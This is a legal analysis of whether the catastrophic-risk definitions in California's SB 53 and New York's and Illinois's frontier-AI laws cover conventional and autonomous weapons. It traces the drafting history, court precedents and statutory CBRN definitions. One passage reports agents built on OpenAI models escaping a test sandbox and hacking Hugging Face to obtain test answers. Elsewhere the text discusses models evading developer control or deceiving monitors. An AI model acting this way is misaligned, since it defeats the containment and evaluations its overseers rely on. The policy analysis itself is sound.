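# Conventional and Autonomous Weapons under the Catastrophic-Risk Definitions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

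## What the state laws say and what the definition controls

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Both require the companies that train these models to assess the risk that a model will contribute to a disaster, publish how they manage that risk, and report certain accidents to the state. Neither law bars a company from building or releasing a model because of what the model can do. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to hold developers accountable.

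Most of the duties in the two laws depend on one term, "catastrophic risk", which the two legislatures defined in nearly the same words. The definition names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but not guns, bombs, missiles or drones. Whether it covers those other weapons anyway depends on what the model is doing when the harm occurs, and the answer determines what a company must tell the public and the state.

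### The laws and the companies they cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. His office described it as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the news site Forkast.

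Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and negotiated with lawmakers for a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites a law the governor has just signed. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, published in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the December text and replaced it with one close to SB 53. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

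Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. It argued that the three states have set a de facto national standard because developers operate their models in all of them. An interpretation of the definition in one state is therefore likely to matter in the others, though no state's courts have to follow another's.

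All three laws apply only to a small group of companies. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. The foundation model requirement excludes a good deal of military software. An image classifier that steers a missile onto a tank, however lethal, is not a frontier model because it has narrow training data and performs only one task.

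A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York and Illinois, "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would have no obligations under those laws. The SB 53 text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no such definition.

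Renting access to a frontier model and building it into a drone does not make a weapons maker a frontier developer. The danger can still be attributed to the company that trained the model, because the definition covers harm from that company's "deployment" of the model, which includes letting an outsider combine it with other software.

The three laws differ mainly in how the states run them:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
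|---|---|---|---|
| Date of signature | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final text) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Responsible office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
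| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois signing date comes from the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and the office in the state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

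### The definition and the model's three roles

The definition has a harm threshold, three clauses describing what the model must be doing, and three exclusions.

The threshold requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as property loss.

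The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things. Under the weapons-assistance clause, the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Under the unsupervised-conduct clause, the model, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Under the loss-of-control clause, the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

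Wiley's alert adds a requirement to the loss-of-control clause that the evasion show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause in the enacted New York text has no such requirement. The quoted words come from the separate definition of a critical safety incident, and adding them to the loss-of-control clause would make it much narrower.

The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm done by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

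None of the three acts defines "conventional weapon" or "autonomous weapon." In ordinary use, a conventional weapon is any weapon that is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, such as a rifle or a truck bomb made from fertilizer. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, such as a drone that searches an area for vehicles and dives on whichever it finds. Most autonomous weapons are also conventional, because "autonomous" refers to who or what picks the target and "conventional" refers to the means of harm. A drone that a pilot steers remotely all the way to its target is conventional but not autonomous.

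Uplift is the ability a person gains from using a model. If a novice fails to build a working detonator from manuals and web searches but succeeds with a model's coaching, the difference is uplift. The acts do not use the word, but the weapons-assistance clause concerns much the same thing. The clause's requirement of expert-level help and the exclusion for public information together leave out most cases in which a model repeats what a library could have supplied.

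The weapons-assistance clause covers a model that helps a person do harm. The unsupervised-conduct clause covers a model that does the harm itself, and the loss-of-control clause covers a model that has escaped the control of the people in charge of it. Only the weapons-assistance clause lists weapons. The other two don't specify the means, so they can cover harm done with a conventional weapon as well as harm done with a nerve agent.

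An explosive charge that kills 60 people in a crowd can fall inside or outside the definition, depending on what the model did. If a man built and set off the charge with expert advice from a frontier model, the case is outside on the ordinary reading of the clauses, because the model only gave assistance and the weapon was conventional. If the same model flew the charge into the crowd on a drone with nobody supervising it, the case is inside, because a human who did that on purpose would commit murder. The case is also inside if the model escaped its operator's control and then used the drone.

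The opening legislative findings of SB 53 partly explain this pattern. They single out the dangers of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not an attack by a person with conventional weapons. The dangers they single out correspond fairly closely to the three clauses.

### Duties that depend on the term

The main duty is for large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the review before a model is released or used extensively in-house. The company chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any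 material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The acts define the framework as protocols for catastrophic risk only, so a developer does not have to set a threshold for a model's ability to help someone make a pipe bomb or plan a mass shooting. A developer may add one voluntarily, but it is uncertain whether an attorney general could then penalize the company for ignoring it. The acts punish failure to follow the framework, and a voluntary threshold of this kind may fall outside the framework as they define it.

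A company that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer has to list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. A watchdog could not make the same complaint about a missing assessment of explosives or firearms unless the company had promised one.

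A large frontier developer must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. In California, developers submit them through an online portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The same portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents, including from members of the public.

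A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

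The definition of catastrophic risk governs only the second and fourth of these entries. If a developer lost control of a model and it injured one person with a rifle-carrying robot, the developer would have to report the incident, even though one injury is far below the threshold of 50. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

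All three states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the act. This part of SB 53 repeats the definition of catastrophic risk with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so it also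 covers a frontier developer's smaller models, but the list of weapons is the same. An engineer who warned that a model was giving expert help with car bombs could not rely on the "catastrophic risk" ground, but could still use California's general whistleblower statute if its conditions were met.

Illinois has a similar section. It requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, as SB 53 already does, although Davis Wright Tremaine says the channel goes beyond California's law.

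The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, and only a state attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The publicity from a violation may well matter more than the fine.

### What happens to a risk outside the definition

The duties that depend on the term do not apply to a risk outside the definition. The developer need not set a threshold for it, assess it before release, or summarize it for the public or the state. The developer must report harm from it only if the event also involves stolen weights or a loss of control that injures someone.

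*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that account, an omission from the definition tends to persist, because if developers do not have to report on help with conventional weapons, legislators will have less evidence on whether such help is a serious problem and less reason to extend the law.

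In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Even this breach may not have triggered a reporting duty. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with the four kinds of critical safety incident, which all three states define alike. Three require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and they doubted that the breach met every part of it.

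California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The breach involved no weapon, but the same wording would apply to a near miss with one. If a model took over an armed drone and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

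Each of the three acts provides that its duties add to those under existing law and do not limit anyone's rights or remedies. A person who builds a bomb with a model's help still violates any applicable state explosives laws. The victims may still try to sue the developer for negligence, but they cannot cite a breach of the acts' duties.

The definition also limits which city and county rules SB 53 overrides. The law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city ordinance on AI help with firearms would concern a different risk, so on its face the provision would not override it. Illinois, by contrast, reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

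By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, the agencies' yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029, are to include any recommended changes to the acts, and these could include changes to the list of weapons.

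## Earlier drafts and what was removed from them

Earlier versions of the catastrophic-risk definition would have covered more of the harm done with conventional weapons than the enacted version does. California's Legislature passed a broader definition in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed another in 2025, which the 2026 chapter amendment repealed. SB 53's original wording was also broader in most respects. There is no known record of legislators in either state considering conventional weapons when they made these changes.

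### Four versions of the definition

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", so the definition of that term determined which models a company could release, as well as what it had to disclose.

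New York's first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed in June 2025 as S6953-B. It kept the term and the ban, and its wording on crimes closely follows SB 1047. By July 2025, SB 53 used the term "catastrophic risk" and listed dangerous acts in a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives the July 8 wording. California enacted the September 5 wording, and New York copied it in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

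| | SB 1047 (August 2024) | First RAISE Act (June 2025) | SB 53 (July 8, 2025) | Enacted definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | At least $500 million (not for the CBRN clause) | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
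| Weapons named | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN |
| Crimes covered | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | The same, under New York's penal law | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Human involvement | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "No meaningful" intervention | "Limited" intervention | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
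| Causal verb | Caused or materially enabled | Caused or materially enabled | Materially contribute | Materially contribute |
| Single event required | No | No | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Evading control listed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None | None |

All four versions name the same kinds of weapon. The legislatures removed broader wording elsewhere in the definition that would have covered guns and bombs indirectly.

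### What the older wording would have covered

The comparable-severity clause in SB 1047 came closest to covering conventional weapons in general. Suppose a frontier model had helped a man build a truck bomb that killed 80 people. The bill did not name explosives, but it did list mass casualties from a cyberattack, and 80 deaths from a bomb are just as grave. Because the clause compared harms by their severity and not by the means of causing them, a developer's argument that the drafters meant to cover only the four kinds of weapon they named seems weak. The developer might have done better with the bill's exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, since much material on explosives is public.

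SB 1047 already had a catch-all clause by June 2024 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). Neither the first RAISE Act nor the July 2025 version of SB 53 had one. Such a clause covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it leaves developers unsure what to assess. No one involved is on record giving that or any other reason for leaving the clause out.

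SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also covered a wide range of crimes by a model acting with little or no human involvement. A model that flew an explosive drone into a crowd would have met that part of the definition, as it would today. A model that coached a user through building a bomb might also have met it, because both texts included aiding and abetting, but it is unclear whether the condition on human involvement would have been satisfied. The user directs the conversation, which looks like human intervention, but there may be nobody supervising what the model writes.

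The first version of the RAISE Act had a rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as the bomber in this example. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The enacted definition has no equivalent rule.

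An early 2025 text of SB 53 also covered aiding and abetting, in its definition of "critical risk", but the July 8 version did not mention it. The July 8 version covered any "serious or violent felony", a phrase that the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 had also used. California's Penal Code lists these felonies, which include arson and setting off explosives with intent to injure. The committee's July 16 amendments added murder and assault by name, and "serious or violent felony" had been removed by September 5.

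The shorter list matters most for attacks on property. If an unsupervised model sent explosive drones into an empty oil terminal and caused $2 billion in fire damage, all three earlier versions would probably have covered the attack as arson. The enacted unsupervised-conduct clause does not, because arson is not among its listed crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The attack would count only if it was part of one of those crimes or the model had evaded control. The shorter list also no longer covers killings through ordinary recklessness or gross negligence, which are usually manslaughter, although killings through extreme recklessness can still be murder in both states.

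The wording on supervision especially affects armed drones. If an operator takes two seconds to approve each target that a model selects, human oversight is plainly limited, but it is much less clear that there is "no meaningful" oversight. The developer can therefore argue that the enacted phrase does not apply, an argument it would not have had under either earlier California text.

The July version of SB 53 could also have applied to autonomous weapons through its definition of "dangerous capability", which covered a model's capacity to do the listed things. Under the committee's July amendments, a developer would have had to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and report to the state when a model first reached one. A model able to carry out a shooting through an armed robot, with limited human intervention, would arguably have the capacity for a violent felony. The developer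 would have had to address that capacity even if it saw no material risk of mass casualties. In September, legislators merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, and capacity alone no longer triggered any of these duties.

SB 53 widened the definition by adding the loss-of-control clause, which neither definition of critical harm contained. The July 16 amendments also widened it by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50. The lower threshold matters more for conventional weapons than for biological ones, because a bombing or mass shooting can easily kill or seriously injure between 50 and 100 people, while an engineered pandemic would far exceed both figures. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" narrowed the definition, because a string of smaller attacks no longer counts as one event.

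### The reasons on record

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest models and did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not criticize the definition of critical harm or its catch-all. He then convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A press release on the California State Senate site quoted the group's finding that evidence of CBRN and loss-of-control risks had grown. The enacted definition has a separate clause for each of those risks.

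The working group had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that models add beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave one general reason for the choice of harms, which was that each listed capability would once have required expert knowledge. This explains why biological weapons were included better than it explains why assault and theft were, since those take no expertise. The same reasoning could also justify leaving out conventional weapons, because people could already get guns and build bombs without AI. The committee did not make that argument, and it would not apply well to a sophisticated guided weapon.

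The individual changes are less well explained. The committee's July analysis listed the new casualty figure among its "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and gave no reason for lowering it from 100 to 50. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Its examples included the merger of the two definitions and the new federal-activity exclusion, but it did not say who had asked for either. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the last two rounds of amendments to September 2 and 5. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments.

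The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, quotes a letter from the main business groups opposing the bill. In it, they complained about the focus on large companies, the handling of trade secrets, the whistleblower section and the size of the penalties, but did not ask for a shorter list of crimes or weapons. Anthropic did not raise conventional weapons either in its letter of support, which appears in the same analysis.

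The committee came closest to the subject in a footnote in both its July and September analyses. It noted there that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks by nearly 100 experts, does not address lethal autonomous weapons, and added that these are typically narrow systems developed for that purpose. The footnote describes the scope of the survey, not the bill, but it shows that the committee's staff knew about such weapons and associated them with specialized software, which SB 53 does not regulate.

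New York's enacted wording came out of negotiations over the whole bill. Hochul opened them with a text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won the 72-hour reporting deadline and a dedicated state office but gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. Route Fifty reports no bargaining over the crimes or weapons in the definition.

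Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two New York texts, describes the new definition as using "the same general categories of model conduct" as the old one. This is broadly true but understates the change, because the new text omits aiding and abetting and most of the crimes in the old one. New York probably dropped that wording because California's text lacked it, not because anyone in Albany had objected to it.

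### How courts use deleted wording

Courts in both states start with the words of a statute and generally give its drafting history most weight when the words are ambiguous. California judges may then consult earlier versions of the bill and committee analyses. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeals court treated legislators' rejection of a provision in the original bill as highly persuasive evidence that the act should not be read to include it. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998). Legislators had dropped a passage that would have applied new limits on claims against employers to pending cases. The court treated the omission as significant and held that the limits did not apply to those cases.

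Deleted wording carries less weight when it comes from a different bill. The California Supreme Court said in *Ingersoll v. Palmer* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of what legislators intended. SB 1047 went further than most failed bills, since both houses approved it, but its comparable-severity clause was in neither the July 2025 text of SB 53 nor the enacted one. A California court would therefore learn little from the clause's omission from SB 53. The court would not need the omission to reject a catch-all, because judges cannot add one that the Legislature did not write.

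The drafting history matters more for the argument that the definitions cover help with bombs. In both states, a person who intentionally helps someone commit murder can be guilty of murder. A lawyer could therefore argue that when a model helps a bomber, its conduct would be murder if a human had done the same. The unsupervised-conduct clause would then cover the help, even though the weapons-assistance clause does not mention bombs.

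New York's history counts against this argument, because the repealed act expressly included aiding and abetting and its replacement does not. California legislators removed similar wording from SB 53 before July 2025, and later narrowed its provision on hacking. The July version covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the enacted clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. Legislators kept assistance in the provision on CBRN weapons, which suggests that they meant it to count only for those weapons.

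The lawyer could reply that the words on aiding and abetting were redundant, since helping a murderer is already murder, and that New York dropped them only because it was copying California. The course of the negotiations gives this argument some support. But courts usually presume that a legislature changes a statute's wording to change its effect. The lawyer would also have to show that the bomber's own part in the conversation was not meaningful human intervention.

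The deletions help a developer much less if its model itself fires the weapon. California's legislators added murder and assault to SB 53 by name, and no version of either state's definition limited those crimes to particular weapons.

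## Help with weapons: what counts as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear

When a person carries out an attack and a frontier model only helps, the weapons-assistance clause is usually the only part of the catastrophic-risk definition that can apply. None of the three AI laws defines the four kinds of weapon in that clause, or the phrases "expert-level assistance" and "creation or release". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but no kind of weapon.

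Each developer has to decide what "chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear" means when it writes its frontier AI framework, and a court would decide if an attorney general disagreed. Judges normally give undefined words their ordinary meaning, and they often look at how other statutes use them. Several statutes define these weapons in detail, but they differ on whether to put bombs in the same category.

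### Definitions elsewhere in federal and state law

The broadest definition is in § 2332a of the U.S. Code, which makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction. It covers weapons meant to kill or injure with toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. It also covers "any destructive device", a term defined in the federal firearms chapter. That chapter's *§ 921. Definitions* lists bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive. Guns with a bore wider than half an inch generally count too, except sporting shotguns.

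A single hand grenade is thus a weapon of mass destruction in federal criminal law, while an ordinary rifle is not. Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under § 2332a for the homemade bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon. The label is a poor guide to a weapon's destructive power. From 1998 to 2004, § 2332a covered grenades but expressly excluded chemical weapons such as sarin, which had just received their own chapter.

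Congress has defined "weapon of mass destruction" more narrowly elsewhere. The definition for foreign-intelligence surveillance, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, includes an explosive or incendiary device only if it is designed, intended or able to cause a "mass casualty incident". A large truck bomb would qualify, but one grenade might not. The U.S. Code's *§ 2302. Definitions* (2024), which applies to federal programs for defense against weapons of mass destruction, lists only toxic chemicals, disease organisms and radiation.

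Federal law covers chemical and biological weapons in separate chapters. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), a toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and its type and amount suit that purpose. The term also covers devices specifically designed to do harm through the chemical's toxicity, and equipment specifically designed for use with those devices. Congress took this definition from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning such weapons, and enacted it in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

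For biological weapons, the U.S. Code's § 178 covers microorganisms and infectious substances that cause disease in people, animals or plants, or that spoil food, water or equipment. A crop disease could therefore count even if it never made a person ill. This matters because $1 billion in property damage can meet the AI laws' harm threshold without any deaths. The section separately defines toxins, which are poisons that come from living things. A toxin such as ricin can be both a chemical and a biological weapon, but the overlap makes no difference under the AI laws because they list both.

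California's Penal Code has its own definition of a weapon of mass destruction, in section 11417 (reproduced by FindLaw). It covers chemical warfare agents, weaponized biological agents, nuclear and radiological agents, and the intentional release of industrial chemicals as a weapon. It also covers certain vehicles, vessels and aircraft if an attacker uses them to cause widespread death or injury by fire, explosion or the release of an agent. A heavy truck carrying a bomb could therefore meet the definition, but the same bomb in a suitcase would not, although the state's separate laws on explosives would apply.

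New York's terrorism statutes include *criminal use of a chemical weapon or biological weapon in the second degree*. The more serious first-degree crime applies to "select" agents, which state health regulations identify. Neither crime covers ordinary explosives. The accompanying definitions, as published by the New York State Senate, refer to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Definition | Where it applies | Explosives | Incendiaries |
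|---|---|---|---|
| § 2332a with § 921, U.S. Code | Crime of using a weapon of mass destruction | Yes, including a single grenade | Yes |
| § 1801(p), U.S. Code | Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Yes, if linked to mass casualties | Yes, on the same condition |
| § 2302, U.S. Code | Defense programs | No | No |
| § 229F, U.S. Code | Chemical weapons crimes | Only in a device designed to poison | Only in a device designed to poison |
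| § 178, U.S. Code | Biological weapons crimes | No | No |
| California Penal Code § 11417, from FindLaw | State weapons-of-mass-destruction crimes | Only if they spread a listed agent, produce a nuclear yield or involve a listed vehicle | Only if they spread a listed agent or involve a listed vehicle |
| New York's chemical and biological weapons crimes | State terrorism law | No | No |

### Why the list leaves explosives out

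Federal criminal law's definition of "weapon of mass destruction", a phrase the AI laws do not use, lists bombs separately from chemicals, biological agents and radiation. If "chemical weapon" already included a bomb, the separate entry would be unnecessary. The federal crime of bombing public places, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, similarly separates "explosive" from "other lethal device", which covers toxic chemicals, biological agents, toxins and radiation. The AI laws contain counterparts to the chemical, biological and radiation entries but not to the entry for bombs.

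The form of the list supports the same reading. It has four items and no word such as "including" or "similar" that would extend it to other weapons. California's legislators used open wording in the findings that introduce their weapons-of-mass-destruction law, California Penal Code section 11416, which refers to weapons "including, but not limited to" the same four types. They could also have borrowed a broader definition by cross-reference, as Congress did when it brought the firearms chapter's list of bombs into § 2332a. SB 53 has no such cross-reference, and the federal and California definitions apply by their own terms only to the section, article or chapter that contains them. A court can consult those definitions to see how lawmakers use these words, but they do not bind the court.

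If bombs counted as chemical weapons because an explosion is a chemical reaction, almost every modern weapon would count too, and the words "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" would no longer distinguish anything. A lawyer might argue for that reading because the AI laws did not adopt the Convention's requirement that the chemical act on the body. But the same reading would make a rifle a chemical weapon, because burning propellant drives the bullet.

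A better argument is that state laws about catastrophic risk should cover expert help with a bomb that could kill hundreds of people. People commonly use "CBRN" and "weapons of mass destruction" for much the same group of weapons, and federal law puts a bomb that can cause mass casualties in that group. Congress has also grouped at least one conventional weapon, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, with unconventional ones. Its 2004 findings, printed next to the federal biological weapons provisions, describe these missiles, atomic and radiological weapons and the smallpox virus as a grave risk to the country. It gave the crimes involving anti-aircraft missiles and radiological devices the same penalties, with a minimum of 25 years in prison.

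The argument gives a reason a legislature might want to add explosives, but it does not show that any listed word covers them. Congress wrote a separate section for the missiles and did not call them radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI laws also have a separate harm threshold, so a court does not need to read the list of weapons as another measure of severity. For an ordinary bomb, the reading that excludes explosives is much stronger.

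### Toxic action and the *Bond* case

The defendant in the leading American case on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" was Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who learned that her husband had gotten a friend of hers pregnant. Over several months, Bond spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, whose definition of a toxic chemical is broad enough to include many household products.

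In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the convictions under that statute. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned that an ordinary speaker would not say Bond had used a chemical weapon, given the substances and the circumstances in which she used them. He also relied on the federalism principle that Congress should speak clearly before a court reads a federal statute to cover a local assault that states normally prosecute. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute's definition plainly covered Bond's conduct, but he would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

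The federalism argument in *Bond* does not apply when a state court interprets its own state's law, and the decision does not bind state courts on that question. Its discussion of ordinary meaning is still useful. The justices disagreed about how far ordinary meaning could narrow a written definition, but SB 53 has no written definition of a chemical weapon, so Scalia's objection would not arise.

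*Bond* also helps to answer the argument that bombs are chemical weapons because explosives are chemicals. In ordinary speech, a chemical weapon is one that poisons people, such as mustard gas or a nerve agent, so the term doesn't cover an artillery shell just because it contains a high explosive. The Convention's test makes this idea more exact by requiring harm through a chemical's action on life processes, whereas blast and shrapnel injure people by force.

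A weak substance can meet the treaty test for a chemical weapon without being one in the ordinary sense. The federal chemical weapons chapter needs express exceptions for pepper spray used in self-defense and for police riot control because its definition includes chemicals that only incapacitate people temporarily. The AI laws have no such exceptions. They may not need them under *Bond*'s approach, and the harm threshold would exclude nearly all incidents with such substances anyway.

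### Mixed and borderline weapons

#### A truck bomb with added chlorine

In Iraq in 2007, insurgents blew up trucks carrying chlorine, an industrial chemical that armies had used as a poison gas in the First World War. A bomb with chlorine added to poison people is a chemical weapon in ordinary speech and under the Convention's test. It would also count as a toxic-chemical weapon under Section 2332a, regardless of the explosives.

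A developer in California would find it hard to argue that chlorine is not a "chemical weapon" because it is an industrial chemical. The legislative findings in section 11416 give this argument some support, since they mention chemical weapons "as well as" industrial or commercial chemicals used as weapons. But section 11417 lists phosgene and hydrogen cyanide among the chemical warfare agents, and both have ordinary industrial uses. The federal definition also applies to toxic chemicals whatever their origin.

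When a chemical weapon explodes, the blast may cause all the deaths and the gas little harm. The AI laws do not seem to require the poison itself to cause the deaths. The deaths must arise from a single incident in which the model helped to create or release a chemical weapon. The same reading applies to a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. California's definition expressly includes dirty bombs, which are the standard example of a radiological weapon even though the explosion may be the deadliest part.

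The answer is less clear if the model helped only with the explosive. The charge spreads the gas, so it is part of the weapon, and section 11417 describes weaponized agents as substances prepared for dissemination by explosive or other means. On that reading, expert help with the charge is help in creating a chemical weapon. The weapons-assistance clause has no requirement of knowledge about what the user plans to add. But if the user added the chlorine later and the model's advice was about an ordinary bomb, the developer could argue that the model had assisted with a different weapon.

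#### An attack on a chemical or nuclear plant

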